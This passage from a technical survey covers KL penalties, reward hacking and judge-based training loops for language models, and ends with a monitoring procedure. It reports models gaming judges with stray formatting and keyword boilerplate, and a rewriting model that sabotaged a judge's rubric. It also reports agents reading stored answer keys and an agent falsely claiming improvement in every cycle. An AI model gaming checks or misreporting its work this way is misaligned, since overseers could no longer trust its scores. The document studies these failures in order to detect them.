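Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, directly tested whether a trait grows stronger when a model trains on its own outputs. They gave a model a trait, such as superstitious optimism, a mystical and effusive tone, or contempt for humanity, then trained each new version on text generated by the previous one. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers to 12 questions for coherence and the strength of the trait, both out of 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth cycle or later, its score was at least 15 points higher than in the first model with the trait.

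When each cycle restarted from the original model and trained it to imitate text from the latest version, traits mostly held steady or faded. In one set of 270 runs on free-form documents, only 12 amplified the trait. Chat training amplified traits in some runs, but most of these effects disappeared when the researchers repeated the runs with a different random seed.

DPO gave a different result. The preferred outputs came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model, to simulate users who always prefer the newest version. When each cycle used the previous checkpoint as both its starting point and its reference, traits grew across a wide range of settings and became extreme in some runs. When each cycle used the original model for both, traits grew only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and they stopped growing after the second cycle.

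The growth was easy to miss. In many runs the coherence score stayed high while sentences became very short, as in "You aren't the storm. You're the shore." Variety also rose at first because the model found new ways to express the trait. A developer watching for the loss of variety in Chen and colleagues' formulas would therefore have seen no warning until the text began to break down.

Roe and colleagues recommend limiting the number of DPO cycles that build on one another. Wolf and colleagues found that restarting from the original model was the most reliable choice when a reward model received fresh labels each round. Neither finding isolates the effect of the anchor. Roe and colleagues changed the starting weights and the reference together, so their experiment doesn't test whether a fixed anchor alone would have stopped the trait from growing in a model that kept its weights from cycle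 to cycle. The experiment also had no judge, because the newer output won every comparison by design. A judge might stop preferring the trait once it became extreme, or, if the judge were a copy of the policy, its preference for the trait might grow stronger.

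## Where the KL penalty fails

Even with a fixed anchor, the KL penalty limits only how far a policy moves, whether the change is good or bad. Some bad changes add almost no KL divergence, so the penalty does little to prevent them, and it discourages some useful changes because they add a lot.

### Rare outputs with enormous scores

In the blessing example, the judge overrated the odd reply by 2 points. Some reward models have no upper limit on their scores, so in principle a strange output could score a million. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as true quality plus the judge's error, and works out how much reward a policy can gain for a given KL divergence.

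Whether a limit on the KL also limits the average reward depends on how quickly very high rewards become rare. In a *light-tailed* distribution, such as the bell curve, the probability of a value above t shrinks at least exponentially as t grows. In a *heavy-tailed* one, such as the distribution of wealth, it shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the original model's rewards have a light tail, a limit on the KL does limit the average reward, and the gain shrinks to zero as the KL does. If the tail is heavy, then for any target average reward, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy meets both.

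Suppose that under the original model the reward exceeds t with probability t^−2. One output in a trillion then scores above a million. A new policy writes such outputs one time in a thousand and otherwise behaves like the original. Its average reward rises by at least 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000, and its KL divergence is

0.001 × ln(0.001 / 10^−12) + 0.999 × ln(0.999) ≈ 0.0207 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.02 nats.

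Every policy in this table raises the average reward by at least 1,000. Rarer and more extreme outputs give the same gain with even less KL divergence.

| Outputs scoring above | Chance under the original model | Share under the new policy | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 1 in 100 million | 10% | 1.5 |
| 100 thousand | 1 in 10 billion | 1% | 0.17 |
| 1 million | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.020 |
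| 10 million | 1 in 100 trillion | 0.01% | 0.0022 |

With a light tail, where the reward exceeds t with probability e^−t, adding 1,000 to the average would cost at least 993 nats.

In the heavy-tailed case no value of β helps, because the sum Z in the one-round solution is infinite and no best policy exists. If the enormous scores come from the judge's errors, true quality stays about where it started, because nearly all the outputs are unchanged. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. A controller that holds the KL at a target doesn't prevent it either. Kwa and colleagues expect that, at a fixed KL, a policy would raise its score more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers.

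The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training might not find them. A run that samples a few million texts would almost certainly never sample a one-in-a-trillion output, and reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the policy has sampled. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would grow together.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They scored strings of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Most of the scores followed a bell curve, and only the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They then searched for high-scoring strings by changing one token at a time. The best string scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward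 by only about 0.02 points. A stronger search might have found a worse case, but this is fair evidence that these two models are light-tailed.

Most judges in closed loops can't fail this way because they return bounded scores: a 0 or 1, a probability, or a mark out of five. Capping the scores of an unbounded reward model also prevents this failure, but it introduces a different error where real values are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid ruinous losses.

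The KL penalty can fail even when the judge's error is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty keeps raising true quality if quality and error are both light-tailed, quality has no upper limit, and error is independent of quality. The last condition rarely holds. For example, a judge might score excellent and terrible answers exactly but make large random errors, averaging zero, on mediocre ones. The highest scores then go mostly to mediocre answers with large positive errors, so selecting for ever higher scores brings average quality back to its starting level.

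### Bad habits that are cheap from the start

The KL penalty is weakest against faults the original model already has. If that model does something with probability p, a policy that does it every time but is otherwise unchanged has a KL divergence of ln(1/p) nats from the original. For a habit that appears in 1% of the original outputs, that is only 4.6 nats.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found this problem in *ARMOR* even though a program checked the answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm with no KL penalty (which shares its name with the problem set used for Self-Rewarded Training). The model's score on the 2024 AIME peaked after 140 steps, then fell while its accuracy on the training problems kept rising.

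The researchers resumed training from the peak model with a KL penalty, using that model as the reference. With β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, the penalty only delayed the fall in score. With β at 1, the score stopped falling but also stopped improving. Performance deteriorated quickly when they used the original base model as the reference.

After 100 further steps, Huang and colleagues measured the KL in both directions. Raising β sharply reduced the reverse KL, which the penalty measures, but the forward KL fell much more slowly. The policy was still writing text that was likely under the reference, but it had stopped using many of the reference's ways of solving problems. They conclude that it had narrowed to a few shortcuts that worked on the training problems and failed on new ones. Their measurements are more direct evidence of the loss of coverage than of the shortcuts.

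ARMOR replaces the penalty with examples. Each group of sampled solutions includes one correct solution written by the reference model, and the training objective treats the policy and the reference as a mixture. The average score over three competition tests rose from 40.6% at the peak to 45.8%, and with Qwen3-8B-Base it rose from 45.6% to 54.3%. The researchers chose which checkpoints to report by their scores on one of the three tests, which probably inflates the results a little. The method also needs an answer key to identify the reference's correct solutions. Without one, the judge would have to pick them, and errors it tends to accept could end up in every group.

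The KL penalty on a habit can be small even if the habit is uncommon in the reference model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a reference model trained to imitate people will also give some probability to simple behaviour that no person would show. In an unfamiliar situation, a good predictor has to be uncertain about what people would do, and reinforcement learning can then amplify any behaviour the predictor hasn't ruled out.

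The proof covers an ideal predictor that mixes all computer programs and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. For every program that imitates people, another behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, then pursues reward, so no past data can distinguish the two. If the switch takes 20 extra bits to write, the switching programs hold at least 1/2^20 of the total weight, so following them after the event adds at most 20 × ln 2, or about 14 nats, to the KL divergence over the whole remaining life of the model. More human data tightens this bound only by making the simplest unprecedented event more complicated, which happens extremely slowly.

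No real model is such a predictor, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mistral's open model Mixtral, which played both a teacher and a student in a conversation. They trained the teacher, rewarding it for each student reply according to how positive a sentiment classifier rated that reply. A fixed penalty per token had either failed to restrain the teacher or stopped it from learning, so they built a network that could not exceed a set KL budget for the whole 256-token conversation.

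With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages, and the student replied with empty messages too. Each empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and because the messages were empty, the conversation had room for many more replies. The teacher used most of its budget on the first few empty messages, after which the original Mixtral also predicted that the pattern would continue. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same less reliably. GPT-3.5 preferred the untrained teacher's conversations to the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time and to the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time.

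A KL budget of 10 nats lets a policy always choose a behaviour that has a probability of one in 22,000 under Mixtral. Cohen and colleagues doubt that one in 22,000 real teachers would keep silent when a student writes "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the policy was within 10 nats of Mixtral but further than that from the people Mixtral imitates. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the share of silent turns stayed level or rose, although the KL per token was lower. Developers should therefore monitor the total KL for a whole output or conversation, since a low average per token can hide a large KL from a change in behaviour at the start.

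The experiment used a handful of runs with one model and a crude reward, so it confirms only that a policy can turn an imitator towards simple behaviour with only a small KL penalty. The proposed remedy is a more pessimistic reference model. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible model of the human demonstrator, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability. Staying near that reference would guarantee staying near the demonstrator, but nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

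Majority voting also lets a policy raise its reward with little KL penalty, because the reward depends on only a few tokens. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Peek at the Answer* that the penalty adds up over every token, so changing only the final answer is penalised much less than changing a whole chain of reasoning. If the reference would write "1" after a given calculation one time in a million, always writing it adds 13.8 nats of KL divergence, however long the calculation. At the weight of 0.001 in Self-Rewarded Training, that takes 0.014 off a reward of up to 1. This fits the behaviour of the collapsed model that worked out 68.4 grams correctly and then answered 0.

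Ye and colleagues also use a proof for a simplified model to explain why the collapse spreads from one question to all. The model's preference for each answer includes a term that all questions share. When "1" wins the vote on some questions, the update raises that term, which makes "1" more likely to win on the others. The proof assumes that the KL penalty is too weak to dominate the reward.

One remedy lets the vote set the reward but blocks updates to the answer tokens, so the model has to change its reasoning to get a higher reward. This kept answers varied in the reported runs. Across nine benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.3%, against 41.4% for plain voting at its best checkpoint and 43.9% for training on true answers. The method also used a finer-grained reward than a plain vote, so the improvement can't be credited to the blocking alone. The claim that blocking deters collapse assumes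 that collapsing would require changing much of the reasoning. But the model could end its reasoning with "so the answer is 1", and the method does train those tokens.

### Whether the penalty is only early stopping

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that the penalty didn't lead to better outputs at the same distance from the original model, a benefit that might still have justified using it. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. They then trained policies against the smaller models and tracked the large model's score, which they treated as the true score, as the policies moved away from their starting point.

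The true score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the curve

true score = d × (a − b × ln d),

where a and b depend on the small reward model. On this formula, the policy has lost all its gains by the time its KL is e² (about 7.4) times the KL at the peak. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the fall came later.

Gao and colleagues then varied the KL penalty, with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. All the policies fell on the same curve of true score against KL. A stronger penalty made a policy settle earlier on the curve, which had the same effect as ending an unpenalised run sooner. At a given KL, the penalty raised the small reward model's score, as expected from the theory, but not the true score. A developer would therefore have overestimated the quality of a penalised policy by more than that of an unpenalised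 one at the same KL. The researchers set the penalty to zero for the rest of the study.

They warned that the result might depend heavily on the training settings. Their algorithm, PPO, also limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version, so even their runs without the KL penalty were somewhat constrained.

Later work supports the curve more clearly than the claim about the penalty. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for the true score. But Lambert writes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (not the 2026 survey of the same name) that a higher penalty does reduce overoptimisation at a given KL, though training takes more steps.

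The best evidence against Gao and colleagues comes from Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes to follow instructions and stopped every run early based on its win rate during training, so a penalty that only acted as early stopping should have added little. But the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, beat the dataset's reference answers 52.8% of the time with the penalty and 44.2% without it. The smaller models gained 4 and 6 points. GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so the gains show better agreement with that model but not necessarily better answers.

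The difference may come from the algorithm. Ackermann and colleagues made one update per batch without PPO's built-in limit on policy updates, so an explicit penalty could have more effect. This is a guess, since neither study varied the algorithm in this way.

Two other results suggest that distance alone doesn't determine quality. In a summarisation task, Ackermann and colleagues compared a fixed anchor with one that moved at intervals. The moving anchor raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter model from 62.2% to 78.1%. None of the weaker penalties they tried with a fixed anchor matched it, although in theory one should have. They attribute this to the long training between moves, which led the policy to regions where small changes to its weights mattered less and the reward model was more accurate. A large frozen reward model set the standard throughout, so the result is weak evidence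 of how a moving anchor behaves when a biased judge is also the only standard.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compared the KL penalty with a method that keeps the policy to the kinds of output on which the reward model is reliable. Policies trained with the KL penalty began to over-optimise at a smaller KL than those trained with the other method. A reward model may be accurate far from the original model in one direction and wrong close to it in another, but the KL penalty doesn't distinguish between these directions because it penalises only distance.

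Kwa and colleagues find the original curves puzzling, because light-tailed errors that are independent of quality should never make the true score fall. They favour the explanation that the errors are not independent, and that outputs with unusually high errors also have features that people dislike. Heavier tails in OpenAI's reward models would also explain the curves.

### Why recent recipes drop the penalty

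ARMOR's runs with β at 1 show that a penalty strong enough to stop a decline can also stop learning. Many developers of reasoning models and agents have decided that the penalty isn't worth the lost learning. Lambert reports in his 2026 lecture that the recipe for GLM-5, a large Chinese model, removes the penalty to speed up improvement. The recipes for Moonshot AI's Kimi models, from K2 to K3, have neither a penalty nor a reference model. Ackermann and colleagues, by contrast, cite a 2025 Kimi report as keeping the penalty for stability, though they may mean an earlier model.

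*Tmax* (2026), a recipe for training small models to carry out command-line tasks, gives the clearest measurement of the trade-off. Lambert, who worked on it, says that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe sets β to zero. Its 9-billion-parameter model solves 33% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, more than much larger models from earlier work.

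In such tasks, the model may take more than 20 turns, and the copy that generates the training text often differs slightly from the copy being updated. In the Tmax runs, training was stable below five turns and less stable beyond ten. Developers now worry more about the gap between these two copies than about distance from the original model. Several recent methods skip the update for any token on which the two copies disagree too much. This steadies each step but, like a moving anchor, doesn't limit the total drift from the original model.

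Dropping the penalty is much less dangerous when a program can check the answer. As the penalty weight β approaches zero, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs. These are correct answers if the program scores them against an answer key, but if a judge scores them, they are the outputs it overrates most, along with any correct answers that score as highly.

Ackermann and colleagues tested both cases on grade-school maths. In one case, a program compared the policy's answer with the true one, and in the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored the policy's answer from 1 to 5. The table gives accuracy on test questions, measured against the true answers.

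| Reward | Policy size (parameters) | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Program | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With the program, the penalty did not help the larger policy and hurt the smaller one. With the judge, the larger policy without a penalty lost nearly all its ability, even though the judge was given the true answer to every question. The policies that hacked the judge did so by adding stray brackets and invented formatting tags. The penalty prevented the worst of this, but the larger policy still scored 17 points below the one trained with the program. The results for the larger policy come from single runs, so only the biggest differences are reliable.

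The study's own method did better than the KL penalty in all four settings, reaching 67.8% with the judge and the larger policy. It penalises steep gradients, on the theory that a judge's exploitable errors tend to form sharp peaks in the reward. Ackermann and colleagues note that it would not protect against a broad, flat error, and a judge's general preference for long answers may be one.

Even without a penalty, reinforcement learning tends to stay fairly close to its starting point. Lambert cites a study which found that it favours the policies nearest to the original model among those that solve a new task. That helps when a correct solution is nearby, but with a flawed judge, the nearest high-scoring policy may just open every letter with praise for the customer.

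Even with checkable rewards, training without a KL penalty has problems. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that at β = 0 the objective no longer refers to the original model, so nothing in it discourages the policy from forgetting other abilities. In *ReToolSQL* (2026), a model learned to write database queries, which a program could run and check. Without a penalty, the entropy of its outputs fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and accuracy soon levelled off. With a β of 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40, and zero after that, the outputs stayed varied for longer and accuracy kept improving. A brief, weak penalty may be enough when the reward is sound.

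Loops that depend on a judge can't safely copy these settings. DeepSeek used a β of 0.001 for its R1 reasoning model, according to Huang and colleagues, but a program could check many of that model's answers. Self-Rewarded Training used the same value with votes in place of an answer key and collapsed. The code model that learned to judge and repair in one adapter drifted mostly in a phase whose formula had no KL term, so the penalty also has to apply to every part of training.

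Many systems now train on some prompts whose answers a program checks and others whose answers a judge scores, and a single penalty strength β suits neither. A developer could instead apply a strong penalty to the judged prompts and a weak one to the checked prompts. None of these studies tested that, and drift on the checked prompts could still change how the model writes on the judged ones, because both train the same weights.

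## Other anchors, and checks from outside the loop

Developers can keep a policy close to its original model without a KL penalty. They can mix human-written text into the updates, pull the weights back towards the original, measure distance differently, or penalise movement only on ordinary prompts.

### Human text, resets and averaged weights

InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, had a KL penalty on every token. It still did worse than GPT-3 on some public benchmarks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, therefore added a term that makes ordinary pretraining text more likely:

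average reward − β × KL(policy, reference) + γ × average log probability of pretraining text,

where γ is the weight of the human text. This greatly reduced the losses, and human labellers liked the answers about as much as before. The extra term probably helps because the KL penalty acts only on answers to the training prompts, while pretraining text covers many subjects that those prompts never touch. It gives the policy no information about which of two replies a customer would prefer.

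Another method keeps a running average of the policy's weights. At intervals, the trainer replaces the policy with this average and resets the average to the original model. In 2023 tests on a translation game, film reviews and a chatbot with 7 billion parameters, the policy recovered quickly after each reset and reached higher reward with less drift.

The protection depends on how slowly the average moves. Suppose training pushes the weights in one direction at a constant speed, the trainer resets every 200 steps, and the average trails the policy by about 200 steps. The policy never gets further than about 400 steps' worth of drift from the original, however long the run lasts. If the average trails by only 50 steps, it retains almost nothing of the original model by each reset, and early in the run the policy restarts about 150 steps further from the original each time.

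Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tested a simpler method, which averages the weights once, after training:

merged weights = α × trained weights + (1 − α) × original weights.

In one study, OpenLLaMA-3B was trained for several rounds on its own highest-scoring outputs. As the reward rose, the model became worse at translation and reading comprehension. Averaging its weights with the original model's gave a better trade-off between reward and lost ability than nearly all the alternatives, including early stopping and penalties on weight changes. A comparison with the KL penalty also favoured averaging. Replaying pretraining text did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks, even when there was four times as much pretraining text as preference data.

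Lin and colleagues recommend an α of 0.2, which by their formula gives the original model's weights a four-fifths share of the average. Letting three blocks of layers have different ratios raised the win rate of one 7-billion-parameter model against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3%, and its reading score from 37.5 to 38.9. These experiments measured forgotten skills and didn't test whether averaging removes a habit learned from a biased judge. Averaging would probably weaken such a habit along with everything else the policy had learned.

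### A penalty that rises faster for rare outputs

Where the KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's, the chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

chi-squared = average over the policy's outputs of (policy / reference) − 1.

If a habit appears in one original reply in a thousand and the policy shows it in every reply, the KL is 6.9 nats and the chi-squared divergence is 999. The difference is larger for the rare outputs with enormous scores that the KL penalty fails to prevent. Each of the four policies in that example has a chi-squared divergence of about a million.

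The table reuses the example of the blessing that initially appears in one in a thousand bank replies. The judge scores replies with the blessing 2 points higher than those without it. The table uses half the chi-squared divergence because it is close to the KL divergence for small changes.

| β | Blessings with a KL penalty | Blessings with half the chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73% | 0.30% |
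| 0.5 | 5.2% | 0.50% |
| 0.2 | 96% | 1.1% |

The KL and chi-squared penalties have almost the same effect on a fault that is common in the original model's replies. If 30% of the original replies praise the customer's question and the judge favours them by the same margin, their share after one round at β = 1 is 76% with the KL penalty and 72% with the chi-squared penalty. The chi-squared penalty also holds back a rare correct answer as much as a rare blessing.

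Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, connect this penalty to a definition of reward hacking. They call a reward a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward across the original model's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the original model's. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times as long as the cars drive roughly as people do.

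They prove that the proxy reward minus a chi-squared term gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. To see why, put both rewards on a scale where the original model has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let r be their correlation. The proxy then equals r times the true reward, plus √(1 − r²) times an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward. No policy can raise the average of that error by more than the square root of the chi-squared divergence, so

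true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √chi-squared) / r.

If r is 0.8 and the proxy gain and chi-squared divergence are both 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If the policy needed a divergence of 4 for the same proxy gain, the bound falls to −0.25 and no longer guarantees any improvement. A developer needs to know r to use the bound, and measuring r takes human labels or ground truth.

Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to the *occupancy measure*, the distribution of situations and actions that a policy encounters over a whole task. An agent that changes each action slightly can end up in very different situations, while a penalty on single actions would barely increase. For a single answer to a fixed prompt, the occupancy measure is the distribution of answers. They tested the method in four settings, of which only RLHF involved a language model. The others were simulators of traffic,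 a pandemic and blood glucose control. Penalising the occupancy measure led to a higher true reward in every setting, and the chi-squared version was less sensitive than the KL version to the choice of penalty weight.

### Habits that spread to other prompts

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an odd habit that spread through training in the company's own models. Starting with GPT-5.1, the models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1's launch. A later investigation traced much of the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

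OpenAI found that a reward signal meant to encourage the playful style of its Nerdy personality scored outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other outputs to the same problem in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. The company applied this reward only with the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of these creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. Some outputs with creature words then entered the training data for GPT-5.5, which could reinforce the habit again.

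In March 2026 OpenAI retired the personality. It also removed the reward signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and needed an added instruction to suppress the habit. Complaints from users and employees revealed the problem, which no evaluation score or training metric had pointed to. It's unclear from the account whether a model or a rule produced the reward, and other signals also shaped these models, so this wasn't a fully closed loop. Still, it is good evidence that a small scoring bias can spread well beyond the prompts it applies to.

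A penalty on a small share of ordinary prompts might contain that kind of spread. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to predict how edits to a prompt would change its own behaviour. In one run, they added a KL penalty on 1% of the training samples, all ordinary chat. On separate conversations, the trained model's KL from the original was 0.03, about the same as from storing its weights in 4 bits instead of 16. The model also kept its ability to reason step by step, which the same training without the penalty damaged. The penalty did not improve its predictions.

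Karvonen and colleagues trained on measured outcomes, without a judge or repeated rounds. In a judged loop, the same penalty would not stop the policy from learning the judge's preferences on the judged prompts. It could only limit how far those preferences spread to other prompts.

### Faults that every anchor keeps

Even if the judge gave every output the same score, a KL or chi-squared penalty would only return the policy to the original model, which opens 30% of bank replies with praise. Resets and averaged weights also pull the policy towards that rate, but never below it.

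Pretraining text adds information from outside the loop, but it only shows how people write in general. To learn whether customers approve of the replies, a developer has to ask them.

### Loops that converge on the judge

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running improvement loops for contract analysis, legal compliance and code review. In these loops, one model rewrote another model's instructions and kept the version that scored best, without changing any weights.

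In one compliance task, a judge checked whether the model's explanations matched those of human reviewers. The judge was more likely to pass explanations that contained certain keywords, so the rewriting model made every explanation begin with a stock paragraph full of them. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model was no better at finding violations.

In another run, the rewriting model replaced a judge's scoring rubric with a placeholder. The scoring program could then no longer read the judge's output and silently entered 3 out of 5 for everything. A constant 3 was closer to the reference scores than the judge's real marks had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop adopted the placeholder. Wrong labels did similar damage when a software fault marked a contract with missing tax clauses as compliant, and the loop deleted the correct tax rules from its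 instructions.

Four successive rewordings of the rubric left the judge's exact agreement with the reference scores at or below the original 46.3%. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised agreement to 51.9%. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because people gave reference scores for only 15 of the 54 code repositories and a model calibrated to those scores supplied the rest.

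Wahi treats the judge's verdicts as advice and leaves the decision to fixed rules. A program rejects changes that add too many examples, alter the output format or tell the model to read files, and the judge can't overrule it. After each accepted change, the system measures the pass rate again and undoes the change if the rate has dropped. Over about fifty iterations, these checks stopped or reversed 13 changes, including one that cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. This is one developer's field report with no control loop for comparison, so it is better evidence of how such loops fail than of how much the rules helped.

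### What an outside check adds

In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) compared different checks on the same agent. The agent edited a website's sign-up pages to attract more sign-ups, and a simulator it couldn't reach counted how many simulated visitors signed up. In each cycle, the agent proposed a change, and a gate either kept or undid it.

One gate relied on the agent's own report. Another used a stronger model, which read the complete files, the changes and its own past verdicts, and was told to reject by default. The last kept a change only if simulated sign-ups rose. Each gate was tested in three runs of six cycles, starting from an average of 33.3 sign-ups.

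| Gate | Harmful or useless changes accepted | Real improvements accepted | Accepted changes that did not help | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 100% | 100% | 56% | 76.7 |
| Stronger model as judge | 40% | 63% | 44% | 86.7 |
| Simulator | 0% | 100% | 0% | 113.0 |

In all 54 cycles, the agent claimed that its change was an improvement. The simulator gate has a perfect record by definition, so the judge's results are the informative ones. The judge wrongly accepted a new banner and list of benefits that lost 23 sign-ups, and wrongly rejected rewrites that would have gained 15 and 16. All the changes sounded reasonable, and nothing in the files showed which features influenced the simulated visitors.

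Success on a second task meant meeting five requirements that anyone could check in the files, such as having an email field. The same judge made no mistakes on this task, but the agent's own report was still unreliable. The simulator gate worked almost as well (110.0 sign-ups) when it told the agent only whether it had accepted the change, without the numbers. With three runs per gate, the size of these differences is uncertain.

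Outside checks have faults too. When the agent removed the email verification step, the simulator counted this as an improvement, although, as the judge had objected, a real business might get only more fake accounts. In Wahi's loops, agents found stored copies of the correct answers and scored 100% on a set of 47 contract cases, compared with 68.1% when they had no access to files. The cheating was discovered because one case had a faulty answer that no honest analysis would produce. Wahi now plants such cases so that a perfect score triggers an audit.

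A check also applies only to the part of the output being checked, so checking final answers did not stop the reasoning text from drifting in the models Sullivan and Koller trained.

### A monitoring procedure

Before the first round, the developer should save copies of the original model and judge, and set aside some prompts that will never be used in training. People then mark a sample of the original model's replies to those prompts, or the developer checks the sample against an answer key. In each later round, the developer logs the following.

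| Measure | How to compute it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Judge acceptance | Share of outputs the judge accepts | Rises while the held-out score doesn't |
| Held-out score | People or an answer key mark a fresh sample of replies to the reserved prompts | Flat or falling |
| KL from the original model | Log ratio summed over each whole output, then averaged | Sudden jump, or steady growth |
| Output length | Average number of tokens | Grows faster than the held-out score |
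| Diversity | Number of different answers, or average similarity, among eight replies to one prompt | Falls sharply |
| Vocabulary | Words whose frequency has risen most since the original model | Any that readers find odd |

The vocabulary list is meant to catch habits like the goblins, which would barely affect the other measures. If the judge also trains, it should rescore a fixed set of old outputs each round. A rise in acceptance on that set means the judge has become more lenient.

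The most important comparison is between the judge's verdicts and people's verdicts on the same replies. For each reply, the developer records +1 if only the judge accepts it, −1 if only people accept it, and 0 if they agree. The average of these numbers is the judge–truth gap. Suppose g is the gap and D is the share of replies on which judge and people disagree. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, the developer needs about

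n = 7.84 × (D − g²) / g²

labelled replies. In round two of the invented bank run, the gap was 10 points. If the judge and the customers disagreed on 30% of replies, the bank needs 7.84 × (0.30 − 0.01) / 0.01, or about 228 labels.

| Gap to detect (percentage points) | Labels needed if judge and people disagree on 30% of replies |
|---|---|
| 25 | 30 |
| 10 | 228 |
| 5 | 933 |
| 3 | 2,606 |

At one to ten dollars a label, 228 labels cost $228 to $2,280 a round. Very small samples are almost useless. Most of Wahi's held-out sets had four to eight cases, so a single case moves the score by 12 to 25 points. On the largest held-out set, with 19 cases, the score rose by 10.5 points, compared with 11.1 on the training cases. Wahi considers this the only result large enough to support a claim that the improvement generalised.

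Noise in the labels can hide part of a gap. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If they all match a shared standard equally often and make errors independently, about 16% of individual labels are wrong. When only 20% of replies are good, labels with that error rate would mark about 30% as good, and a true gap of 47 points would look like 37. Having several people label each reply reduces this error, as long as they don't share the judge's biases.

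With 228 labels, a gap above about 7 points is unlikely to be chance. If the judge was already lenient before training, the developer should test how much the gap has grown since then. Detecting a 10-point rise takes about 460 labels in each of the two samples. A gap above the threshold in one round is a reason to read a batch of outputs. The run should stop when the gap exceeds the threshold in two consecutive rounds while judge acceptance is rising and the held-out score is not. Requiring two rounds makes a false alarm less likely. If each round uses a fresh sample and there is no real gap, the measured gap would exceed the threshold at least once in ten rounds about 22% of the time, but in two consecutive rounds less than 1% of the time.

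In the bank's training run, the first alarm would probably come in round two. The bank would stop after round three, when the gap reached 25 points, and go back to the round-one model. A jump in KL divergence or a collapse in diversity should also pause the run until someone has read the outputs. If a planted impossible case passes, the run should stop at once.

Restarting with the same judge would repeat the drift. Where a program can compare answers, the bank could have the judge commit to its own answer before it grades. For letters, the bank would need to change the rubric or retrain the judge on fresh human labels. Labels used for retraining can no longer serve as a held-out check, so the bank has to collect a separate set for the next round.
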